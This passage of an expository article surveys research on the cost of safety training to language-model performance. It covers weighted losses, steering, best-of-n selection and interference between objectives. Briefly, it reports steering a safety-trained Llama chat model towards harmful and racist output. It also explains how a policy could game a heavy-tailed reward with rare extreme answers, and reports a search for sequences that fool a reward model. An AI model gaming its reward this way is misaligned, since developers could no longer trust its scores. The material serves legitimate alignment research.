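These results agree with the theory but give limited support for applying it to safety. Orca is a general instruction dataset that covers tasks such as summarisation and reasoning, so the "alignment loss" in these experiments doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. The theorem also concerns identical inputs, while the comparison between code and general text is about similar ones. Code differs from general text in other ways that could affect the gap. Limited capacity may also have contributed, because the fine-tuning adjusted only about 8.4 million parameters.

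Another experiment better isolates the effect of the outputs. Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4 contain the same prompts, but an older OpenAI model wrote the responses in Alpaca, and GPT-4 wrote those in Alpaca-GPT-4. As a substitute for Orca, whose responses also come from GPT-4, Alpaca-GPT-4 preserved the original training better than Alpaca did at every positive λ. This matches a second theorem in the paper, which bounds the loss of safety by a term proportional to 1/λ plus terms for the mismatch between the original and substitute data.

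Chen and colleagues also tried limiting how far fine-tuning could move the weights from those of the aligned model, without using any safety data. They prove that safety degrades at most in proportion to that distance if the safety loss changes smoothly enough near the aligned model. In their experiments, this method kept the alignment loss low but improved performance on the new task less than the weighted sum did.

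Overlap also seems to matter when safety training comes first and task training follows with no safety term. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that a model's safety training lasted better when its safety data were less similar to the later fine-tuning data.

Performance and safety training can still conflict when they use separate datasets, however. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports training models on 4,000 harmful queries with safe responses, mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 general instructions. If every example counts equally, going from 4,000 to 20,000 general instructions is like lowering λ, the relative weight on safety, from 1 to 0.2. Adding general data reduced both the loss of general performance and the gain in safety. The queries and instructions came from different collections, so identical prompts with different desired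 outputs probably don't explain the conflict. The models may have applied refusals too broadly, or the two kinds of training may have competed for the same internal features.

### One hidden unit for two targets

Competition for internal features is easiest to see in a very small model. Suppose the urgency model now gives separate scores for how soon the patient needs care and for the harm from delay. The desired outputs no longer conflict. But suppose the model has only one hidden unit, which computes a weighted sum z of the message's features. The performance score is a₁z and the safety score is a₂z. Training can set a₁ and a₂ independently, but both scores have to use the same z.

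Assume that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that each target is also a weighted sum of them. Each target's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the cosine of the angle α between the two arrows is the correlation ρ. The hidden unit's weights form a third arrow in the same plane, at an angle φ from the performance arrow. The correlation between z and the performance target is then cos φ. With the best a₁, the error on performance is sin²φ, and the error on safety is likewise sin²(α − φ).

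If the targets are perpendicular, the safety error is cos²φ, and the weighted sum of the errors is

sin²φ + λ cos²φ = λ + (1 − λ) sin²φ.

The total is smallest at φ = 0 when λ is below 1, so the unit is used only for performance, and at φ = 90 degrees when λ is above 1, so the unit is used only for safety. At λ = 0.9, for example, the model predicts performance perfectly and learns nothing about safety, and at λ = 1.1 the reverse happens. At λ = 1, every angle between these two gives the same total. A second hidden unit removes the conflict, because each target can then have its own unit and both errors fall to zero at any positive weight.

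Partly correlated targets allow a more gradual compromise. With ρ = 0.6, a safety weight of 0.25 turns the hidden unit's arrow about 7 degrees towards the safety target. The performance error rises from 0 to 0.016, and the safety error falls from 0.64 to 0.52. At equal weights, the arrow lies halfway between the targets, and both errors are 0.2.

The following table compares the performance error at λ = 1 for the model with a single score and the model with separate scores.

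| Correlation ρ | One score for both targets | Separate scores, one hidden unit | Separate scores, two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 (tied) | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a single score, the error at equal weights is (1 − ρ)/2. For separate scores and one hidden unit, it is (1 − |ρ|)/2 whenever ρ isn't zero, so the sign of the correlation has no effect. If the safety target is the exact opposite of the performance target, the same z predicts both, and training makes a₂ negative. A model with only one score can't output both a number and its opposite. Extra hidden units don't help it, because a single unit can already compute the compromise.

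A language model produces only one stream of text, so on any given prompt it resembles the model with a single score. But on different prompts, its later layers can use the same internal feature in opposite ways, much as a₁ and a₂ can have opposite signs. A negative correlation between two objectives therefore suggests a serious conflict if they concern the same prompts, but not necessarily if they concern different ones.

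### Shared capacity and transfer between tasks

In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) study the general version of this model, in which several tasks share a layer of hidden units and each has its own output. They prove that a linear model with at least as many shared units as tasks can give every task the solution it would have reached alone. If there are fewer units and the targets are perpendicular and of equal size, the smallest total error is the number of tasks minus the number of units, which is 1 for two tasks and one unit, as in the example. They also find that two tasks can share one unit well only if the absolute value of the cosine between them is close to 1.

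When capacity is limited, the effect of joint training depends on the tasks' inputs as well as the angle between the targets. In one of their simulations, the cosine between the two tasks' ideal weights was about 0.96. Training on both tasks improved performance on the first when the inputs for both varied in the same directions. When the inputs varied in different directions, joint training made performance on the first task worse unless the second had many more examples. A safety dataset can therefore interfere with performance even if the two objectives have almost the same ideal solution, because its examples may give the model little information about the features that matter most for performance.

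More capacity doesn't always improve a model's results on new data. If each task has its own units, no task benefits from what the model learns on the others, and the model may overfit tasks with few examples. Wu and colleagues tested this on six text classification tasks using LSTMs, a type of neural network. The best shared network averaged 85.1 percent accuracy with 100 units, while the best separate networks averaged 82.6 percent with 1,205 units in total.

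Accuracy fell on some individual tasks, which the average does not show. It fell from 85.7 to 78.7 percent for classifying types of question, and from 91.5 to 89.5 percent for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The two largest gains were on a set of film reviews and a second dataset that extends it, so the shared network may have benefited from seeing related sentences twice. On the other four tasks, average accuracy fell from 84.3 to 83.5 percent.

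### Frontier points that weighted sums miss

Limited capacity can also give the Pareto frontier dents that weighted sums can't reach. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows when this happens in linear models with a shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the frontier shrinks to a single point where every task reaches its lowest error, and any positive weights lead there. The same is true of nonlinear networks that are wide enough. In one construction, the number of hidden units is the number of training examples times the number of tasks, or 40,000 units for two tasks with 20,000 examples. This is enough to fit the training data exactly but doesn't guarantee good results on new data. Large language models have many more units than the models in these proofs but also have far more to represent, and a later section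 covers how crowded their features are.

With a single hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if one can reverse the signs of some targets so that no two are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two targets, since reversing one makes a negative correlation positive. The frontier for performance and one safety target therefore has no dent in this setting, although if the targets are perpendicular, everything between the two extremes is tied at λ = 1. Dents can appear with three targets, such as performance, harmlessness and honesty. If all three pairs are negatively correlated, reversing one target makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative.

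Hu, Xian and colleagues tested this on data from a robot by training a model with one hidden unit to predict three torques. They tried 100,000 random weightings of the three objectives, and the resulting models mostly did well on one or two of the predictions and badly on the rest. Two methods designed for training on several objectives found more balanced solutions that the weighted sums had not produced.

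Developers can fill in such dents by choosing at random between two trained models each time they need an output. This mixture's average losses lie on a straight line between the two models' losses. In the robot experiment, mixtures of weighted-sum models did better than the balanced solutions from the specialised methods.

A language model samples its responses at random, which may make dents less likely. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy in reinforcement learning if policies can choose actions at random. *Panacea* (2024) proves a similar result for the main methods of training language models on examples and human preferences. Its proof uses the fact that a mixture of two output distributions is also an output distribution. However, a model with limited capacity may be unable to represent that mixture, so the result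 depends on the same kind of flexibility as the theorem of Chen and colleagues.

Missing part of the frontier seems to matter little on common benchmarks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding up the losses, combined with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. According to *AutoScale* (2025), several other large experiments support this result, but finding good weights still usually takes many training runs.

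## How the cost grows with the amount of optimisation

With linear scores and a round budget, the forgone gain is a fixed share of the budget B. If the two objectives are unrelated and equally weighted, the model's performance gain is 29 percent below the largest possible, whether training moves the model a little or a lot. The share is no longer fixed when performance is already near its peak. A small step towards safety then lowers performance very little, but the loss grows faster than the safety gain as the step gets larger. The share can also change when developers pick a few extreme outputs from many, because nearly every choice may depend on only one of the two scores.

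### Starting at the performance peak

Suppose earlier training has already brought performance to a peak. No small change raises it, so the performance gradient is zero and makes no angle with the safety gradient. The loss from a step then depends on curvature, which measures how quickly performance starts to fall away as the model leaves the peak. For a small step δ,

performance loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

safety gain ≈ g·δ

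Here g is the safety gradient and H is a matrix that holds the curvature of performance in every direction. For a step of length d in a direction with curvature h, the loss is ½hd². In the table, h and the slope of safety are both 1.

| Step length | Safety gain | Performance loss | Average loss per unit of safety | Loss for the next small unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
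| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Gaining the first 0.1 units of safety lowers performance by only 0.005 units. By a step of length 4, the model has lost twice as much performance as it has gained in safety. Training on the weighted sum stops where performance is falling by λ units for each unit of safety gained, which in this example is at a step of length λ. The curvature limits the step, so the developers don't need to set a separate limit.

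At the peak, performance-only training would add nothing, so the forgone gain equals the absolute drop and a before-and-after comparison captures all of it.

The loss also depends on which route the model takes. Suppose a move of one unit along either of two axes raises safety by 1, but performance has a curvature of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. Moving 0.5 along each axis raises safety by 1 and lowers performance by 1.26. Moving 0.01 along the first and 0.99 along the second gives the same safety for a loss of 0.05. In general the cheapest direction is H⁻¹g, which favours the axes where performance is flat. (Gradient projection, which a later section covers, also looks for directions that leave performance alone.)

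Few models are exactly at a peak. Pretraining maximises the likelihood of text, so a pretrained model may be near the peak for that score but still on a slope for accuracy on medical questions. Suppose performance at first falls by 0.05 per unit of distance, and the curvature is still 1. A step of 0.01 then lowers performance by 0.00055, of which 0.0005 comes from the slope. Slope and curvature contribute equally at a step of 0.1, and curvature contributes more at larger steps. The quadratic rule can fail for very small steps as well as for very large ones, where the curvature may no longer be constant.

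### Steering a model's activations

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that steering follows the same pattern. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The researchers collect pairs of texts that represent opposite behaviours, subtract the activations for one text from those for the other, and find the main direction of the differences. They multiply the vector for that direction by a strength r and add it to the activations at several layers while the model answers a question.

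Their alignment score A is the probability of an aligned response minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If A₀ is the score without steering, the theorem is

A ≥ tanh(kr/2 + arctanh A₀).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The proof is easier to follow in terms of odds. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The theorem assumes that steering raises the logit of every aligned answer by at least kr more than that of any misaligned answer. The odds of an aligned response therefore grow by a factor of at least e^(kr), and converting odds back into A gives the formula. (The paper's main text leaves out the division by 2, but its proof includes it.)

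Suppose a model starts with a 25 percent chance of responding safely, so that A₀ = −0.5, and k = 1. The theorem guarantees a chance of at least 48 percent at r = 1, 71 percent at r = 2 and 95 percent at r = 4. This minimum rises almost linearly in the middle and levels off at the top. A model that starts at 1 percent is guaranteed only 7 percent at r = 2, because the almost linear stretch starts at a larger r when the starting chance is lower.

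Wolf and colleagues measure helpfulness as the probability P of a correct answer, which starts at P₀. They assume that the steering vector has nothing to do with the question, which is the steering equivalent of unrelated objectives. The vector's effect on the logits of the most likely answers is therefore random, and it is as likely to favour a wrong answer as the right one.

Random changes produce a quadratic loss, as a simple example shows. Suppose the model is 80 percent sure of the right answer on many two-answer questions. Steering raises the logit of the right answer, relative to the wrong one, by 0.5 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the others. The probabilities become 86.8 and 70.8 percent, averaging 78.8 percent, a loss of 1.2 points. With changes of 1 instead of 0.5, the average falls to 75.6 percent, a loss of 4.4 points. The gains and losses nearly cancel, and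 the net loss roughly quadruples when the changes double. If the model had started at 20 percent, the average would have risen by the same amounts, so random changes mostly damage what a model already knows.

The paper's theorem is a limit on P that holds for most questions:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + c²r²/2)).

Here c measures how strongly steering disturbs the logits, and a, which is at most about 0.5, reflects how loose the limit is. Because of a, the limit starts above P₀, and it guarantees a loss only once it falls below P₀, when r exceeds about √2/c. For the values of c that fit the experiments, 0.33 to 0.66, this threshold lies between r = 2.1 and r = 4.3. For gentler steering, the evidence for a quadratic loss comes from the measurements and from the cancelling of random changes, not from the theorem.

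Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained version towards harmless and non-racist responses. The chat version had already been trained for safety, so they steered it towards harmful and racist responses instead. They measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the average behaviour score in every case.

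While steering the models with the same vectors, the researchers asked them multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark on international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The probability of the correct answer was highest near r = 0, fell roughly as a parabola on either side, and approached the 25 percent of random guessing under very strong steering. The researchers describe the loss at r = 2.5 as "still not too great". The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a programming test, also peaked near zero. They ran further tests on Llama 3.1 8B and cite similar trends that Anthropic found when it steered Claude 3 Sonnet.

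They also checked the assumption of randomness. Among the ten most likely answers to each question, the changes in logits relative to the correct answer were approximately normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to r. This supports the assumption for questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. But a question about a toxic dose of paracetamol is closely related to harmlessness, so the vector might consistently favour a refusal over the right answer. The loss would then also have a linear part.

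The support for the alignment theorem is weaker. Fitting the main-text formula to the observed behaviour gave a rate of 0.5 to 3, which corresponds to a k of 1 to 6 once the division by 2 is restored. Measuring directly how far steering separates the two kinds of answers gave 0.1 to 0.4. The behaviour changed much faster than that separation guarantees, which is consistent with a lower bound but means the bound would have predicted the change poorly. In the test with harmful instructions, the models also always gave their most likely response, so the response to each instruction switched abruptly from one behaviour to the other. The average curve was smooth because the responses to different instructions switched at different steering strengths.

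Steering is also only a partial guide to training. According to the paper, one step of preference training is equivalent to steering at a strength equal to the learning rate. But over many steps, training can correct damage to other abilities, while a fixed steering vector can't.

### Picking the best of many answers

Developers can apply a combined score without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and developers keep the one with the highest score. The amount of optimisation here is the number of answers, n.

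Suppose that performance and safety both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of ρ, and measure each in standard deviations. If the developers choose by performance alone, the best of 100 answers is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If they choose by the combined score, that score rises by 2.51 of its own standard deviations, and performance rises by 2.51 times its correlation with the combined score. At equal weights, the covariance of performance with the sum is 1 + ρ and the standard deviation of the sum is √(2 + 2ρ). The correlation is therefore

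(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

This is the same fraction that the weighted-sum formula gives at λ = 1. The table lists the resulting performance gains in standard deviations.

| Answers per question | Performance only | Joint, ρ = 0.5 | Joint, ρ = 0 | Joint, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.81 | 2.29 | 1.62 |
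| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.34 | 2.72 | 1.93 |

For unrelated objectives, the forgone gain grows from 0.45 standard deviations with 10 answers to 1.13 with 10,000, but it is always 29 percent of the possible gain.

Leike proposed measuring the loss as extra computation, and by that measure it looks much larger. To match the performance of the best of 100 answers chosen for performance alone, joint selection needs about 320 answers at ρ = 0.5, about 3,000 at ρ = 0 and more than two million at ρ = −0.5. The numbers are this large because each further improvement in the best answer takes many more samples than the one before.

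Lanoy Hazel described this kind of selection for animal breeding in the 1943 paper *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*. Breeders combine several traits of an animal into one weighted index and breed from the animals that score highest. Each trait then improves in proportion to its correlation with the index, and a trait that conflicts with the others improves more slowly or declines.

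Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to a similar rule. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(ts), where s is the combined score in standard deviations and t is larger when the penalty is weaker. If s has a normal distribution, this moves the whole bell curve up by t and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence between the new curve and the old one is t²/2, so

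gain in combined score = √(2 · KL).

At equal weights, the performance gain is again the score's gain in standard deviations times √((1 + ρ)/2). If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning could raise the score by 2.69 standard deviations, slightly more than the 2.51 from sampling.

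In these terms, the distance moved is √(2 · KL). The forgone gain is proportional to that distance, so it doubles when the KL divergence quadruples. If performance starts at a peak, the loss is proportional to the square of the distance and quadruples along with the KL divergence. To tell how fast the loss will grow, developers therefore need to know whether performance had room to rise, as well as the KL divergence of the training run.

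Accuracy has an upper limit, unlike a normally distributed score. If a model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, its score on that question has a standard deviation of 0.49, and answering correctly every time would raise its accuracy by only 0.82 standard deviations. The larger gains in the table are impossible in this case.

### When one score has a heavy tail

Joint selection preserves a constant share of performance only because both scores are normally distributed. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, produce extreme values far more often than normal distributions do.

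Suppose performance is normally distributed, the safety score exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, and the two are independent. Among 100 answers, the highest safety score is typically about 10 and the second highest about 7. Among 10,000, they are about 100 and 71. The gap has grown from about 3 points to 29, while the best performance among the 10,000 answers is less than 4 points above average. The answer with the highest safety score is therefore chosen almost regardless of its performance, so the expected performance gain is close to zero and smaller than with 100 answers.

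*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It splits a measured reward into the true value of an output and an independent error, and selects outputs whose total exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. The proof holds for any two independent quantities with such tails, including performance and a weighted safety score. The safety weight doesn't matter in the limit, because multiplying a heavy-tailed score by 0.01 leaves its tail heavy.

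Limiting the KL divergence from the original model doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose that, with the same safety score, one answer in a million scores above 1,000, and training makes the model give such answers once in a thousand times. The model behaves as before the other 999 times, but its average safety score rises by about 2 points, for a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the score were normally distributed, that divergence could raise the average by only 0.11 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues show that for any heavy-tailed score, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by occasionally giving answers with enormous scores.

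If the tails are light and the two parts are independent, stronger selection keeps raising the true value, without limit if the true value is unbounded. Zero correlation isn't enough to guarantee this. In an example from the paper, the true value is normal and uncorrelated with the error, which has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high totals come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range with large errors, so the average true value can't rise much above 1 however strict the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the better outputs within that range, which raises the limit to 1.) A safety score that is noisier for mediocre answers than for excellent ones could limit performance in the same way, even if the measured correlation didn't reveal the problem.

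Whether this happens in practice depends on the scores that developers use. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to score responses as human raters would. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model as well. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that fool Starling, but found none that would let a policy gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

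The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are general reward models rather than safety scores. Still, heavy tails don't seem to explain why training on an imperfect reward often goes wrong. The researchers suspect that the errors in the reward depend on the true value.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but if the extreme values reflect real differences, the cap removes them. If a safety score can't fall below −10, for example, a fatal dosing error might score the same as a badly worded warning, and training would then penalise both equally.

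### How an objective can improve and then decline

All of these calculations use the correlation at the start of training. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe what happens from one step to the next. If training takes a small step of size η towards a higher combined score s, the average of any single reward r changes by

η × Cov(r, s),

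plus terms of order η². The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, calculated over the answers that the model currently gives. The derivation takes one line. A small step multiplies the probability of each answer by roughly 1 + η(s − average s), and averaging r with these new probabilities adds η times the covariance.

When the objective is performance plus λ times safety, its covariance with performance is Var(performance) + λ Cov(performance, safety). If both scores are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this equals 1 + λρ, so performance falls only if λρ is below −1. This is the earlier condition for an absolute drop, except that ρ now changes as the model does.

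Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that has two possible answers. Suppose one is long and correct, the other is short and wrong, and the combined score rewards brevity so much that the wrong answer scores 1 point higher. Each step then adds η to the log-odds of the wrong answer. With η at 0.5, a model that starts out giving the wrong answer 10 percent of the time gives it 58 percent of the time after 5 steps and 94 percent after 10. Accuracy falls from 90 to 6 percent while the combined score rises at every step.

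With only two answers and fixed scores, the sign of the covariance never changes, but it can change with more answers. In the insulin example, the four answers had accuracy marks of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and caution marks of 6, 8, 2 and 4, so their combined scores at λ = 1.5 are 17, 18, 7 and 8. Training first removes the two low-scoring answers, which raises average accuracy from 5 to 6.7. The model then chooses only between the first two answers, for which the correlation between accuracy and caution is −1, compared with 0.6 at the start. The more cautious answer is less accurate but scores one point higher, so further training lowers average accuracy towards 6.

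### A comparison of weighting methods

Lu and Jiang looked for such declines in small language models. They trained models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. None of these is a safety target, but the experiment pairs performance with other qualities developers want. They compared nine methods of combining the objectives. Some use fixed weights, others adjust the weights during training, and four work on each objective's separate gradient.

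They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly below its own peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of the 30 runs, which included runs with a tenth method of their own. Accuracy was always the objective that fell. The model mattered more than the method, since 18 of the 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. The following table shows how far accuracy fell from its peak in single runs, in percentage points.

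| Model | Fixed equal weights | The researchers' own method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 14 | 4 | 10 to 42, except one that failed to learn |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 12 | at least 10, with the same exception |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 20 | 4 | no interference |

A control experiment on the base Qwen2.5 model measured the forgone gain directly. Training for accuracy alone reached a final accuracy of 53.5 percent, while training for all three objectives with fixed weights reached 35.9 percent. The forgone gain was 17.6 points, about a third of the accuracy-only result. Joint training still raised accuracy by about 34 points from a very low starting level.

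The covariance law doesn't explain most of this loss. On MATH-500, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score was negative for fewer than 1 percent of training prompts, yet accuracy fell from about 50 to 36 percent after its peak. In a summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content, although few prompts had negative covariances. The law fits better for helpfulness in an instruction-following task, where the covariance was negative for 42 percent of prompts and helpfulness fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average covariance was still slightly positive, so the law by itself predicts a small improvement, and the fall was hardly larger than the variation between runs.

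Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law covering only a single small step. They suggest that optimisation can also stall at solutions that favour the easier objectives, depending on the model. They derive sufficient conditions for training to reliably approach the best combined score, so a model that fails them won't necessarily stall. The conditions are harder to meet when the model rarely produces the best answer, or when the updates for different tokens cancel out. They concern the combined score, so meeting them doesn't protect each individual objective.

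### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

The researchers' own method is COVER, which an earlier version of the paper called CTWA (Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation). It keeps a running average of the covariance between each objective's reward and the signal that training uses to update the model. Whenever this average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall, and it never lowers a weight. It adds little computation because it doesn't need separate gradients for each objective. With a target above zero, it can raise an objective's weight before that objective starts to decline.

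On average across three runs on the base Qwen2.5 model, COVER with its highest target reduced the fall in accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 points, a smaller improvement than in the single run shown in the table. It raised final accuracy from 35.8 to 43.5 percent, well short of the 53.5 percent from training on accuracy alone, and lowered conciseness from 0.96 to 0.86. A target within the usual range of the covariance didn't help.

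At the higher targets, the covariance never reached the required level, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until accuracy had 74 percent of the total weight. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving accuracy more weight as training goes on. If the other objective were safety, this would amount to lowering λ, and the model would recover performance partly by becoming less safe.

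Results in the other experiments were mixed. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 9.0 points with COVER instead of 14.1, though conciseness was again somewhat worse. On easier mathematics problems, where all the objectives improved together, COVER's final score on each objective was either higher than with fixed weights or within 2 points of it. COVER didn't prevent the summaries from collapsing. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the targets reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and also gave a higher final score than fixed weights. Lu and Jiang conclude that the method works best when an objective declines gradually, because the weights then have time to adjust.

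## Many capabilities at once, and the angles measured in language models

The formulas so far treat performance as a single score, but developers want a medical model to keep many abilities, such as diagnosis, dosing and arithmetic, and safety training can affect each differently. Young extends the geometry to this case and proposes measuring the angles before training to predict which abilities will suffer. Whether this would work depends on the angles in real models and how well researchers can measure them.

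### The tax rate

In Young's theory, the direction of a capability is its gradient in the space of a layer's d activations, scaled to length 1. The capability subspace consists of all linear combinations of these directions. The unit safety direction splits into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part inside.

The part at right angles has length √(1 − τ), so the largest safety gain with no first-order change in performance is B√(1 − τ), as with a single capability. Longer steps can still lower performance through curvature. A capability at its peak has a gradient of zero, so its tax rate is undefined.

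Each capability has its own per-task rate, which is the squared cosine between its direction and the safety direction. These rates add up to τ only if the capability directions are perpendicular to one another. For two capabilities that have cosines a and b with safety and r with each other, the joint rate is

τ = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the two capabilities are diagnosis and dosing. In each row of the table, the per-task rate is 0.25 for diagnosis and 0.09 for dosing.

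| Cosine of safety and diagnosis | Cosine of safety and dosing | Cosine of diagnosis and dosing | Sum of per-task rates | Joint rate τ | Safety gain with both held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.81B |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.87B |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.43B |

In the middle row, holding dosing constant as well as diagnosis leaves the joint rate no higher than the rate for diagnosis alone. This is because dosing's cosine with safety, 0.3, is exactly what its resemblance to diagnosis would produce (0.5 × 0.6).

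In the bottom row, diagnosis and dosing still resemble each other but relate to safety in opposite ways. The safety direction lies close to the difference between the two capability directions, with a cosine of 0.89. Training that holds both capabilities constant can't move along this difference, so it loses most of the possible safety gain. Under the formula, the joint rate can be much higher than the sum, though Young mentions only that it can be lower. Developers who measured only the per-task rates couldn't tell these three cases apart.

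Developers usually want to keep every capability from falling, though, and rarely need to hold each one exactly constant. In the bottom row, a step that leaves dosing unchanged and lets diagnosis improve raises safety by 0.95B and diagnosis by 0.71B. In the other two rows, training for safety alone raises safety by the full B and improves both capabilities. Since the tax rate has no sign, it can greatly overstate the safety gains lost by developers who would let capabilities improve.

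### Two safety targets and one capability

Holding a capability constant also affects the trade-off between two safety targets. If the targets have cosine ρ with each other and cosines a and b with the capability, Young shows that the cosine between the parts of them that remain available is

(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Statisticians call this the partial correlation. Suppose honesty and harmlessness have a cosine of 0 with each other, and cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with a capability. Holding the capability constant raises the cosine between honesty and harmlessness to 0.33. Young concludes that preserving such a capability strictly improves the trade-off between the two safety targets.

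That is true only if one measures each gain relative to the largest gain still possible. A constraint can't make new outcomes reachable. In this example, the largest gain that both targets can make together is 0.71B with or without the constraint. If both cosines were 0.5, the constraint would lower that largest gain from 0.71B to 0.5B. The signs can help developers find capabilities they can protect with little loss, but within this linear theory, protecting a capability never makes the model safer.

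### Overlap from crowding

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Those features can't all be perpendicular, so even unrelated ones overlap slightly. Young distinguishes this crowding from overlap that comes from the tasks themselves. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for example, may both depend on modelling what a reader believes, however large the model is.

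Suppose m′ capabilities are unrelated to safety and have random directions. The squared cosine between safety and a random direction averages 1/d, and the expected joint rate is m′/d. At d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, a single unrelated capability has an expected rate of 0.00024 and a typical cosine of about 0.016. A hundred such capabilities give a joint rate of 0.024, which reduces the no-cost safety gain by 1.2 percent. A thousand give a rate of 0.24 and reduce the gain by 13 percent. With a thousand capabilities, doubling the width to 8,192 would halve the rate to 0.12 and lower the reduction to about 6 percent.

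The overlap that comes from the tasks doesn't shrink as models get wider. If one capability has a cosine of 0.5 with safety at every width, it always contributes 0.25 to the tax rate. Adding a hundred unrelated capabilities gives a rate of about 0.27 at d = 4,096, which falls towards 0.25 in wider models. Young therefore predicts that larger models will lose only the part of the tax that comes from crowding. That part shrinks only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width, because m′/d stays the same if both double.

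The theorem adds squared cosines to get the fixed part, which assumes that the capability directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. If diagnosis and dosing resemble each other, whatever the model's width, the fixed part is their joint rate instead. In the earlier example, this would be 0.25 or 0.81 rather than 0.34.

Young suggests measuring each task's rate in models of different widths to tell the two kinds of overlap apart. A rate that falls as width increases would point to crowding, and one that levels off would point to overlap in the tasks. The leveling off should be easier to detect, because the fall is small. For a single unrelated capability, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 lowers the expected rate from 0.00024 to 0.00012, and small errors in the estimated directions could hide that change.

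### What the theory assumes

Young's paper reports no experiments. Young shows that several published results fit the geometry but doesn't count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them too. The theory assumes linear directions. It also requires that training change the model only slightly, because the directions may rotate after a larger change.

Young also assumes that only average effects matter. A change to a model's weights shifts its activations differently for every prompt, and Young works with the average shift. If a medical model became better at common illnesses and worse at rare ones, the two effects could cancel, and the theory would then show no change. The theory also doesn't cover attackers, who look for the prompts on which safety training worked worst. Young expects the tax for safety against attackers to be higher.

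The scaling prediction also depends on random packing. Real models learn structured representations, so the rate m′/d may be wrong even if the division of overlap into two kinds is right.

Young proposes finding the safety and capability directions before training, calculating the angles between them, and predicting the loss in each capability. Several research groups have measured such directions for other purposes, and their results bear on whether these predictions would be accurate.

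### Looking for separate safety directions

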